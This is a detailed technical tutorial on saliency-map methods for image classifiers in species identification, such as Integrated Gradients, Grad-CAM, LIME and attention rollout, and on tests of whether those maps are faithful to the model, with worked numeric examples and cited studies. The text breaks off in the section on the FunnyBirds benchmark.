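Many networks use a function called ReLU between layers, which replaces negative values with zero. Suppose x measures how conspicuous a wing bar is, and a network with ReLU computes an output f that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, because making the bar slightly fainter or bolder doesn't change the output. A gradient map would therefore leave the bar blank, even though removing the bar would lower the output from 1 to 0.

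### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution was to add up gradients along a path. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image x′ that stands for the absence of evidence, usually a black image, and changes it gradually into the photograph x. The attribution for input i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

where F is the output to explain and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. In the example, with a baseline of 0 and x = 2, the path passes through the points 2α. The gradient is 1 while 2α is below 1, which is the first half of the path, and 0 afterwards. The integral is therefore 0.5, and the attribution is (2 − 0) × 0.5 = 1, the full change in the output.

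Software replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of steps. Five steps put the points at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradient is 1 at the first two, so the estimate is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. With 25 steps it is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the result within 5% of the exact value. Each step needs its own forward and backward pass, so a map takes up to a few hundred times as much computation as a simple gradient.

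The auditor can check the calculation because the exact attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. If the sum falls well short of that difference, the calculation needs more steps.

Sundararajan and colleagues derived Integrated Gradients from a list of axioms, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that these axioms uniquely determine the method only after one has fixed the class of methods and the straight path. Other reasonable choices divide the credit differently. Suppose a score equals the weaker of two field marks, min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated Gradients gives the first mark 1 and the second 0, because the first is smaller all along the path. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches the marks on one at a time and averages over the possible orders, gives each 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues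 thought it somewhat subjective to prefer either answer.

### Why a black cap can disappear

Because the attribution includes the factor (x_i − x′_i), a pixel that matches the baseline gets an attribution of 0, whatever the gradients are. With a black baseline, a bird's black cap therefore cannot appear in the map, even if the classifier would misidentify the bird without it.

The edge filter from the first section, which subtracts the left column of pixels from the right, shows where the credit goes. Place it where a black cap (value 0) on the left meets a white cheek (value 1) on the right, and its output is 3. On an even black, grey or white image its output is 0, so in each case Integrated Gradients has to divide the same total of 3 between the pixels:

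| Baseline | Three cap pixels | Three cheek pixels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Grey (0.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| White (1) | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The filter responds to the contrast between cap and cheek, but the map attributes the response only to the cheek when the baseline is black and only to the cap when it is white. Completeness holds in all three rows, so checking the sum will not reveal that half of the field mark is missing from the map.

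Pixels in real black feathers seldom have a value of exactly 0. A pixel at 0.05 can appear in the map, but it receives only a twentieth of the attribution of a white pixel with the same average gradient.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and conveys no signal. They note that random noise would also qualify, though black may give cleaner edges. Bent and colleagues mention a blurred copy of the photograph as another option. Blurring barely changes the middle of a large, even patch, so the centre of the cap would again receive almost no attribution, while feather texture and sharp edges would stand out. An auditor who suspects that a dark mark matters should compute the map with at least one baseline of a different colour and state which baselines they used.

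The software's "zero" baseline may not be black. Many networks, including the one Simonyan and colleagues used, receive images with the average training image already subtracted. For these networks, an input of all zeros represents that average image, and pixels that match it vanish from the map.

### Grad-CAM

Most ecological studies that publish heatmaps from convolutional networks use a class activation mapping (CAM) method. These methods work from feature maps, which are the grids of activations that a layer produces, one for each filter. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer, where the activations represent fairly complex patterns but still have positions in the image.

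Grad-CAM first gives each feature map A^k a weight, the average gradient of the class score over all Z cells of the grid:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂z / ∂A^k_ij

It then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and replaces negative values with zero:

L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

Suppose there are two feature maps on a 2 by 2 grid, A¹ = [[4, 0], [0, 0]] and A² = [[0, 0], [0, 2]], with weights 0.5 and −1. The weighted maps are [[2, 0], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [0, −2]], and their sum is [[2, 0], [0, −2]]. After ReLU the map is [[2, 0], [0, 0]].

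If the wing in the top left cell counts for the species and the legs in the bottom right cell count equally against it, the finished map shows only the wing. A reader would conclude that the photograph contains strong evidence for the species, although the two cells cancel out.

Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values because they wanted to locate the chosen class, and without this step the maps sometimes highlighted other things. They also describe how to recover the negative evidence by reversing the sign of the gradients. The weights then become −0.5 and 1, and the map becomes [[0, 0], [0, 2]], which shows only the evidence against the species. An auditor can draw both maps, or skip the ReLU and use one colour for positive values and another for negative.

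Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and a partial backward pass that stops at the chosen layer. It requires access to the network's activations and gradients. The target can be a class score or any other number that is a differentiable function of the photograph, such as BioCLIP's similarity between the image and a species name, or the output of a linear probe.

Averaging the gradients loses information about where in the grid they were positive or negative. Suppose a feature map is [[3, 0], [0, 1]] and its gradients are [[1, 0], [0, −1]]. The average gradient is 0, so Grad-CAM gives this feature map no weight. HiResCAM instead multiplies each activation by its gradient, which gives [[3, 0], [0, −1]]. LayerCAM does the same but uses only the positive gradients, which gives [[3, 0], [0, 0]].

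Recent field studies have used Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and LayerCAM. *Habitat Classification from Ground-Level Imagery Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) applied Grad-CAM to habitat photographs, where a map for grassland should highlight the grass and not a surveyor in the photograph. *On Thin Ice* (2025) used HiResCAM and LayerCAM for aerial images because the animals are often small, faint or partly hidden. Bent and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM for large, centred subjects and LayerCAM where species differ in details such as feather edges or ear tufts.

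### Occlusion

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the network. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The attribution for a region r is the fall in the output when the square covers it:

O_r = f(x) − f(x with r covered)

"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" also maps the most probable label for each position of the covering patch. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face changed the top label to "tennis ball". For a bird classifier used in the field, such a map would show which parts of the bird keep the classifier from mistaking it for a similar species.

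It helps to measure the output directly, because the strongest feature may not be the one that most affects the classification. In another image from the same paper, the strongest feature map in the network's top convolutional layer responded to lettering on a car, but the probability of the correct label was most sensitive to the wheel.

The number of times the classifier must run depends on the size of the square and the distance it moves each time. On a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel square moving 16 pixels at a time has 13 positions in each direction, so the classifier must run 169 times. An 8-pixel square moving 4 pixels at a time needs 3,025 runs. The smaller square can pick out finer detail, but it may leave most of a field mark uncovered at every position.

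Occlusion can miss a feature that appears twice. Suppose both wings are visible, each with a bar, and the classifier needs only one bar. The earlier function f describes this case if x is the number of visible bars. Covering either bar lowers x from 2 to 1 but leaves the output at 1, so both bars receive an attribution of 0. Covering both lowers the output to 0. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of no bars gives each bar 0.5.

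The score may fall just because the grey square is unfamiliar to the classifier, as can happen with blacked-out backgrounds. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) therefore fills the covered area with generated scenery, much as the jaguar study did when it removed whole animals.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, or local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, which hides several regions of an image at once. LIME first divides the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It then greys out random combinations of superpixels, runs the classifier on each altered image, and fits a simple linear model to the results.

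A list z′ of ones and zeros records which superpixels are visible in an altered image z. The linear model g(z′) is a constant plus one weight for every visible superpixel. LIME chooses the weights to make this sum small:

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

The factor π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²), where D measures how much an image differs from the original, gives less influence to images that differ more. The value of σ sets how quickly the influence fades. To keep the explanation short, LIME limits how many superpixels can have non-zero weights.

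Suppose there are only two superpixels, the bird's wing and the reeds. The probability of the species is 0.8 with both visible, 0.6 with only the wing, 0.5 with only the reeds and 0.1 with neither. If all four images count equally, the best weights are 0.4 for the wing and 0.3 for the reeds. If σ is so small that the image with neither hardly counts, the best weights are 0.3 and 0.2. The weights differ because hiding one cue lowers the probability less when the other is visible, which a sum of separate effects cannot represent. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting, along with the map, how well the linear model fits the altered images.

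An image with 50 superpixels has about 10¹⁵ possible combinations, so LIME tests only a sample. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* lists the developers' default settings as 50 superpixels and 1,000 altered images. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed around ten minutes to explain one prediction by Google's Inception network. The time depends mainly on how fast the classifier runs.

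LIME can work with very little access to the classifier. The output f can be a yes or no for whether the classifier named the species, so an auditor could in principle use LIME on an app that returns names without scores. Bent and colleagues recommend it for borderline or wrong identifications.

A LIME map cannot be finer than its superpixels. If the software puts a wing bar and the surrounding feathers in the same superpixel, LIME cannot separate them. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019), a case study that includes images of tobacco plants, calls how the image is divided into superpixels crucial to the explanation. LIME uses the Quick-Shift algorithm for this by default, and an audit should record any change.

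Some cues, such as the overall tone of an image, have no specific location. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that hiding superpixels cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". A camera-trap classifier might similarly associate the grey tones of infrared photographs with nocturnal species. Hiding any one region leaves that tone everywhere else, so LIME and occlusion would probably miss it.

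### Attention rollout for vision transformers

A vision transformer has a list of numbers for each patch and often a classification token, an extra list that belongs to no patch. The final layer calculates the class scores from this token. In every layer, an attention matrix records how much information each list takes from every other. The classification token's attention in the last layer is not a reliable saliency map, because earlier layers have already mixed information between the patches.

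Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, developed attention rollout to trace this mixing back to the input. They tested it on text, and researchers later applied it to images. For each layer l, rollout averages the attention matrices of the layer's parallel units, called heads, to get W_l. A transformer layer also adds its input to its output, so every list keeps some of its old content. Rollout represents this with the identity matrix I, in which each list takes only from itself:

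Â_l = 0.5 W_l + 0.5 I

R = Â_L × … × Â_2 × Â_1

The classification token's row of R gives a score for each patch. Software arranges the scores in the patch grid and enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph.

Suppose a network has two layers and two patches, wing and reeds. In the first layer, the wing patch attends entirely to the reeds, and the classification token attends entirely to itself. In the second, the classification token attends entirely to the wing. A map of last-layer attention would give the wing 1 and the reeds 0. Rollout halves the token's attention to the wing, to 0.5, because the token also keeps its own content. It treats the wing patch's content after the first layer as half wing and half reeds, so it splits the 0.5 equally and gives each patch 0.25.

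Rollout needs the attention weights from a single forward pass and no gradients. Abnar and Zuidema warn that it rests on many simplifying assumptions, and it ignores everything the layers compute besides the attention weights. It also does not suit every transformer. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) used it for a standard vision transformer but not for Swin-Tiny, which computes attention within small windows and has no classification token.

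Rollout's main drawback for species identification is that it produces the same map for every species on the list, because its formula contains no class score. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) point this out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. Their own method multiplies gradients by relevance scores, which it traces backwards through every part of the network. This requires careful bookkeeping, according to *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026).

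A simpler version followed from Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. It multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, replaces negative products with zero, and averages over the heads:

Ā = mean over heads of ReLU(∂z_k/∂A × A)

The method starts with R = I and updates R to R + ĀR at each layer. Suppose a network has one layer and one head, and the classification token's attention is 0.5 to the wing and 0.5 to the reeds. If the gradients for species A are 1 for the wing and −1 for the reeds, the wing receives 0.5 and the reeds 0. If the gradients for species B are the reverse, the wing receives 0 and the reeds 0.5. As in Grad-CAM, the map omits evidence against the chosen species.

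*Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (Kibria and Lafond, 2026) used both plain and gradient-weighted rollout in a benchmark experiment on CUB-200, a standard collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Its gradient-weighted version averages all the gradients in a head to get a single weight. In the example above, the average of 1 and −1 is 0, so the head's weight would be 0 and neither patch would receive anything. Two programs can therefore produce different maps under much the same name, so an audit should give the formula.

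Grad-CAM also needs adapting for transformers. The class scores depend only on the classification token's final list of numbers, so the gradients for the patches' final lists are zero, and applying Grad-CAM to them directly would give a blank map. Chefer and colleagues instead used the classification token's attention in the last layer as the feature map.

### What a 14 by 14 grid can resolve

The last convolutional layers of VGG and AlexNet, two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues examined, produce 14 by 14 grids. So does a ViT-B/16 transformer with a 224 by 224 pixel image. Each cell represents 256 pixels (16 by 16). Many later convolutional networks end in a 7 by 7 grid, where each cell represents 1,024 pixels (32 by 32).

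Suppose a bird is 100 pixels long in the image and its wing bar measures 20 by 4 pixels. The bar covers 80 pixels and must span at least two cells, which together cover 512 pixels, so it fills at most 16% of the cells that could be highlighted to mark it. The rest of their area shows other feathers and perhaps some background.

The finished heatmap hides this coarseness because software usually enlarges the grid by interpolation, which blends neighbouring values into smooth contours. A contour that seems to follow the edge of the wing may be only a product of the blending.

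Cropping helps to some extent. If the bird fills 200 pixels, the bar measures 40 by 8 and can fill up to 42% of the cells it touches. But the crop is a different input, and the classifier may identify the bird from different evidence.

A cell's value can also depend on pixels outside its own 256, because activations in late layers depend on a much larger area of the image. A high value over the wing may be partly due to the reeds.

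An earlier layer offers a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM became much worse at distinguishing classes as they moved to earlier layers. They also multiplied the Grad-CAM map by a sharp, pixel-level map from Guided Backpropagation. The combined map for "tiger cat" highlighted the animal's stripes. But Guided Backpropagation alone produced nearly the same map for the cat and the dog in one photograph, so the fine lines in the combined map show details the network responds to, but not which species those details support.

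Input gradients and Integrated Gradients give a value for every pixel, so the grid does not limit them. If the question is about one small mark, it may be simpler to paint out the mark and measure the change in score.

### Why species A and not species B

A map for one warbler species often highlights the whole bird, because most of the features that make a picture look like that species also make it look like other warblers. Chefer and colleagues observed in 2020 that Integrated Gradients and several other gradient methods gave similar maps regardless of the class being explained. But someone identifying a bird usually wants to know what distinguishes the two most likely species.

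The auditor can ask this by explaining the difference between two class scores, z_A − z_B. The difference has a convenient meaning, because softmax divides both exponentials by the same total:

z_A − z_B = log(p_A / p_B)

The difference between the scores for species A and B is the logarithm of the odds of A against B, and the other species on the list do not affect it. In the three-species example the difference is 3 − 2 = 1, so the odds are about 2.7 to 1 in favour of A.

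Suppose Integrated Gradients, starting from a baseline where both scores are 0, gives these totals for three regions of the photograph:

| Region | Attribution for A | Attribution for B | Attribution for A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body, apart from the wing | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Wing | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Reeds | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Total | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The map for A is strongest on the body, but the body hardly helps to tell the species apart. Most of A's lead comes from the wing.

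Here the auditor could subtract one species' map from the other's, because Integrated Gradients preserves sums and differences when both maps use the same baseline. The attributions account only for the change from that baseline, so if a black baseline image already favoured species A by 0.4, they would add up to 0.6 instead of 1.

Subtracting one species' finished map from another's fails for methods that discard signs. Suppose one cell's contribution in Grad-CAM, before ReLU, is −1 for A and −3 for B. The cell favours A over B by 2, but both finished maps are 0 there, and so is their difference. Input gradients of 0.5 and −0.5 also give a difference of 0 once their signs are removed. The auditor should subtract the scores first and then compute the map for z_A − z_B. A second map, for z_B − z_A, shows what favours B.

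With occlusion and LIME, the auditor records z_A − z_B, or the equivalent log odds, for every altered image, so the classifier must output scores for both species. Gradient-weighted rollout can use the same difference as its target, but plain rollout doesn't take a target.

The table gives the question that each method can address, assuming that its map is faithful, which the auditor has to test separately.

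| Method | Question | Access needed | Network runs per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Which pixels would change the score most if they changed slightly? | Gradients | One forward, one backward |
| Integrated Gradients | How much does each pixel contribute to the change in score from the baseline to the photograph? | Gradients | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward |
| Grad-CAM, HiResCAM, LayerCAM | Which broad regions contain features that raise the score? | Activations and gradients | One forward, one partial backward |
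| Occlusion | How far does the score fall when a square covers this place? | Scores only | 169 in the example above; more for finer maps |
| LIME | Which patches matter most when different combinations are hidden? | Scores, or only the top name | 1,000 by default |
| Attention rollout | From which patches could information have reached the classification token? | Attention weights | One forward |
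| Gradient-weighted rollout | Through which patches does attention raise the score of this species? | Attention weights and gradients | One forward, one backward |
| Any method except plain rollout, applied to z_A − z_B | What favours species A over species B? | As for the method, with scores for both species | As for the method |

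## Checking whether a saliency map is faithful to the model

An auditor usually can't check a saliency map directly, because nobody knows which pixels the classifier used. Auditors instead test what should happen if the map is faithful. Changing the weights should change the map, and removing the regions it marks should lower the score. If a researcher has trained a classifier to use a certain cue, the map should mark that cue.

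### Randomising the weights

One first check that takes little computation is to replace a trained network's weights with random numbers and compute the saliency maps again, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues did in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so a map that stays the same cannot show what the trained network learned.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised a network's weights in stages, starting with the layer that produces the class scores and working back towards the pixels. The input-gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as more weights were randomised. Guided Backpropagation, which had produced nearly the same map for a cat and a dog, gave an almost unchanged map even when every weight was random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that map by the Grad-CAM map.

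Integrated Gradients was harder to judge. The junco's outline remained visible after several stages of randomisation because, with a black baseline, the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, so the outline can appear even when the gradients are random. But the signs of the attributions had changed. Suppose four pixels have attributions of 4, −3, 2 and −1 before randomisation, and 4, 3, −2 and −1 after it. A heatmap of their magnitudes looks the same, but the rank correlation of the signed values is only 0.2. An auditor should compare signed maps where the method provides them, and calculate their similarity as well as comparing them by eye.

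An edge detector, which uses no classifier, also produced images much like some of the saliency maps. A heatmap that traces a bird's outline is therefore weak evidence that the classifier used the bird.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) defends some of the methods that failed. It found that the result depends on the task and the images. In one test, each image contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Input gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network, so this test gave no reason to prefer either method. The result probably depends on the images because, when a photograph contains a single prominent object, maps from trained and untrained networks have little else to highlight.

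Randomisation works best for rejecting maps. A map that does not depend on the weights is useless for an audit, but one that does may still mark the wrong place. The check also requires access to the network, which an outside auditor of a phone app will not normally have.

### Deleting and inserting pixels

The deletion test measures whether the pixels marked by the map affect the classifier's prediction. The auditor removes pixels in steps, from the highest score in the map to the lowest, and after each step records the classifier's confidence in the species it first predicted. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall early. The auditor then repeats the test on the same photograph, removing pixels in random order.

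| Share of pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, map order | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Confidence, random order | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The deletion score is the area under the curve of confidence against the share removed. The trapezoid rule approximates it by multiplying the width of each step by the average of the confidences at its two ends:

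deletion score = Σ (x_{i+1} − x_i) × (y_i + y_{i+1}) / 2

Here x is the share removed and y is the confidence. For the map order, the four averages are 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, so the score is 0.25 × 1.4 = 0.35. For the random order, they are 0.85, 0.7, 0.45 and 0.2, so the score is 0.25 × 2.2 = 0.55. A lower score is better, so the map order beats the random order by 0.20. The 0.35 means little without this comparison, because a classifier that loses confidence after any small change will have a low score for every order.

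The insertion test instead starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a larger area under the curve is better.

*BarkNet-Lite* (Ali, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) applied both tests to a classifier that identifies 20 tree species in Bangladesh from smartphone photographs of bark. Over 200 test photographs, Grad-CAM had an average deletion score of 0.298, compared with 0.342 for a random order. Its average insertion score was 0.476, compared with 0.354 for the random order.

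The deletion gap of 0.044 is small compared with the spread of the scores, which Ali and colleagues give as ±0.154. If this is the standard deviation across photographs, the standard error of the average is 0.154 / √200 = 0.011. The gap is about four times that, so it probably isn't due to chance in which 200 photographs they chose. The result is much less reassuring for a single photograph, because if the scores follow a bell curve, about 39% of the photographs have a Grad-CAM deletion score worse than the random average. The insertion result is stronger. Its gap of 0.122 slightly exceeds the spread of ±0.117, and by the same rough calculation only about 15% of photographs score worse than the random average.

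These percentages are only a guide, because much of the spread may come from differences between photographs that affect both orders. Suppose the map and random scores are 0.20 and 0.25 for one photograph and 0.50 and 0.55 for another. The map scores are far apart, but each is 0.05 better than the random score. Auditors should subtract the two scores for each photograph and report the average and spread of the differences. Ali and colleagues give no spread for the random order, so readers cannot work this out.

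Ali and colleagues think the gap is modest because the evidence in bark is spread across the trunk. That is plausible, since removing one patch of fissures leaves many others. They also randomised the last part of the network, which made the maps nearly uniform.

Ali and colleagues also conclude that the classifier relies on bark and not on the background, but the evidence for this is weaker. The photographs were taken from 20 to 60 centimetres away, so the trunk probably fills much of the frame, and even an uninformative map would fall mostly on bark. Ali and colleagues also acknowledge that photographs of the same trees appear in both the training and test sets. A more direct test would use trees that were not in the training set and remove the background from their photographs.

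### What replaces the deleted pixels

Deleting pixels usually means replacing them with something else, and the choice of replacement can decide the result. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compares four ways of deleting patches, using a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. Three fill the deleted patches with black, white or the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, excludes the deleted patches from the transformer's attention calculations, so it needs no replacement colour. The table gives the deletion scores; lower is better.

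| Order of deletion | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM beats the random order by just 0.008, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's lead is 0.176 and HiResCAM's is 0.095. An auditor who used only black patches might wrongly discard both methods. Poolpol and colleagues think the black patches, which were darker than anything in the test scans, made the scans so unlike the training data that the classifier lost confidence whatever the order.

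This may also help explain the small deletion gap in the bark study, although attention masking could not test that explanation because the bark classifier is a convolutional network. The MRI results come from a single model, which was right for only 57% of test scans, so the ranking of the methods may not carry over to field photographs, though the sensitivity to the replacement probably does.

Poolpol and colleagues also point out that it is unfair to compare a map made for one class with a map that is the same for every class. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all classes, its deletion score with attention masking, where lower is better, rose from 0.336 to 0.475. Plain attention rollout scored 0.413, so Grad-CAM's advantage over rollout came from its information about the class.

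### Retraining on the altered images

One way to make altered images familiar to a network is to train it on them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced this approach, called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". ROAR replaces the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, then trains a new network from scratch. If the pixels were important, the new network should be less accurate.

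Hooker and colleagues tested a network that was 76.68% accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday images. When they removed a random 90% of the pixels from the test images, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop without retraining therefore happened because the altered images were unlike those the network was trained on, rather than because information was lost.

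Hooker and colleagues also used Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs. On all three of their datasets, input gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random order, and usually did worse. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from 15 noisy copies of an image, did not help, but squaring each map's values before averaging produced maps that easily beat the random order. VarGrad, which uses the variance of the maps instead of their average, also beat it easily.

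These results are weaker evidence against the basic methods than they appear, because ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained classifier, while an auditor wants to know about the original one. Suppose a classifier tells the two warblers apart using only the wing bar and is right 90% of the time. A perfectly faithful map marks the bar. ROAR removes the bar from every photograph and trains a new classifier, which learns to use the habitat and is also right 90% of the time. ROAR then gives the faithful map the worst possible result because accuracy has not dropped.

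Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different model and that duplicate information can hide the effect of removing pixels. They suggest removing pixels in increasing amounts until all the duplicates are gone. A sharp fall in accuracy is therefore good evidence that the removed pixels were informative, but stable accuracy is poor evidence against a map, especially in field photographs, where habitat and field marks often indicate the same species.

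### Filling the gaps by interpolation

Another flaw in ROAR is that the shape of the removed area can reveal the label. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a network only on the black-and-white masks that showed which pixels a map had selected. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, accuracy was almost 80% with the masks alone, compared with 85% with the full images. The blacked-out jaguars had the same problem, since their outlines remained visible. A map that neatly traces an animal can do badly on ROAR because the hole still has the animal's shape.

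Rong and colleagues proposed ROAD, "remove and debias", which makes the holes harder to see. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting the four side neighbours by 1/6 each and the four corner neighbours by 1/12 each. If the side neighbours are all 0.6 and the corner neighbours are all 0.3, the new value is 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves their equations together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot easily recognise the filled pixels.

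Filling the gaps this way made the results much more consistent. A good map should do well whether the test removes the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring pixels first. With a fixed replacement colour, the rank correlation between the two rankings of methods was −0.01, so they were essentially unrelated. With interpolation it was 0.61. Retraining also became largely unnecessary, because the rankings with and without it had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94, depending on which pixels were removed first. Testing one method took about 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 65 minutes with ROAR. For an auditor, the main advantage is that ROAD tests the original classifier.

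One remaining weakness of ROAD is that it can miss a classifier's dependence on a field mark of a single colour. If the test removes scattered pixels from a bird's black cap, interpolation fills them in from the black pixels that remain. The cap stays visible, so the score may not fall even if the classifier depends on it. An auditor testing such a mark should remove all of it at once.

ROAR and ROAD also give better scores to blurry maps, according to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, presented at a workshop in 2026). In an earlier paper, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM did slightly better on ROAR than the paper's own more detailed method, but the difference disappeared when the researchers smoothed their own maps. Removing a block of pixels takes away more local information than removing the same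 number of scattered pixels, whose values a network can often infer from their neighbours. Some of Grad-CAM's good results may therefore come from its coarse grid. A sensible control is to score a random map blurred to the same degree.

ROAD is still used. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports it together with measures of how well a map overlaps the object's outline. Good overlap makes a map more plausible but does not make up for weaknesses in ROAD.

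### Maps that disagree with one another and with experts

*Challenging the Black Box* (Nieradzik, Stephani and colleagues, 2024) compared five kinds of saliency map for a classifier that identifies nine kinds of hardwood. The images came from a microscope, but the task resembles field identification in that wood anatomists have an agreed list of features for identifying woods. Anatomists marked the key features in 270 images.

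The maps agreed poorly with each other, with an average pixel-by-pixel correlation of 0.17, where 1 would mean a perfect match. Grad-CAM and ScoreCAM, which both use the network's last feature maps, agreed best, at 0.40. None of the maps matched the experts' annotations well either. The highest correlation was 0.26, for input gradients.

These correlations probably somewhat overstate the disagreement. Gradient maps are speckled and Grad-CAM maps are smooth, so two maps could mark the same structure and still have a low correlation. The methods also define "contribution" differently. An auditor can reduce both problems by adding up the scores within each named part, such as wing, head and background, and comparing the totals.

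Nieradzik and colleagues then ran deletion and insertion tests, using the experts' annotations as if they were another map.

| Order of pixels | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 0.218 | 0.910 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.274 | 0.955 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.462 | 0.990 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.530 | 0.978 |
| SmoothGradCAM++ | 0.589 | 0.937 |
| Expert annotation | 0.687 | 0.891 |

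A different map comes out best in each test, but the experts' annotations come last in both. Nieradzik and colleagues consider two possible reasons, that the classifier uses features the anatomists did not mark and that the tests are faulty. A third possible reason is that the annotations mark pixels only as important or unimportant, with no order within either group, which would put them at a disadvantage against a map that ranks every pixel. The comparison does not include a random order, so it is unclear how bad 0.687 is.

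The maps may be faithful even though they disagree with the experts, because a faithful map shows what the classifier used to identify the wood, which may not be what a person would use. If the classifier has learned to recognise a wood by the overall texture of the image, a faithful map should miss the anatomists' features. Agreement would not show that the maps are faithful, because experts tend to mark conspicuous structures, which an edge detector often marks too. *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) criticises earlier studies of potato disease for showing selected heatmaps without measuring how well they agree with experts' annotations. Measuring this would be an improvement, but it would test whether the maps are plausible, not whether they are faithful.

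The auditor has to test the classifier directly to find out whether it or the map is responsible for a disagreement. Jaheen (2026) did this in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* for classifiers that distinguish malignant from benign lumps and calcium deposits in mammograms. The highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on or near the cancer in 58% of images of less dense breasts but only 44% of images of dense ones. Judging by these figures alone, the maps seem less reliable for dense breasts.

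Jaheen then filled in each cancer with the surrounding tissue and measured how far the classifier's score fell. Jaheen did the same with up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast and subtracted their average effect. By this measure, the classifiers relied less on the cancer in dense breasts, so some of the maps that missed it may have been faithful. In 94% to 99% of the images in a ROAD test, removing the most salient pixels first lowered the classifier's score more than removing the least salient first.

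The same procedure would work for a wing bar, using patches of equal size elsewhere on the bird for comparison. If painting out the bar changes the classifier's output no more than painting out the other patches does, a map that doesn't highlight the bar may well be faithful.

### Birds with known parts

Researchers can better determine which parts of an image a classifier uses if they generate the images themselves. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) created 50 artificial bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. Because the birds are computer-generated, researchers can remove one part without disturbing the rest of the image. The 50,000 training images included birds with missing parts, so removing a part did not produce an unfamiliar kind of image.

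Hesse and colleagues removed each part in turn and recorded how far the score for the species fell. They then compared the order of these falls with the order of importance in the map, using the rank correlation ρ averaged over the test images:

correctness = 1/2 + ρ/2

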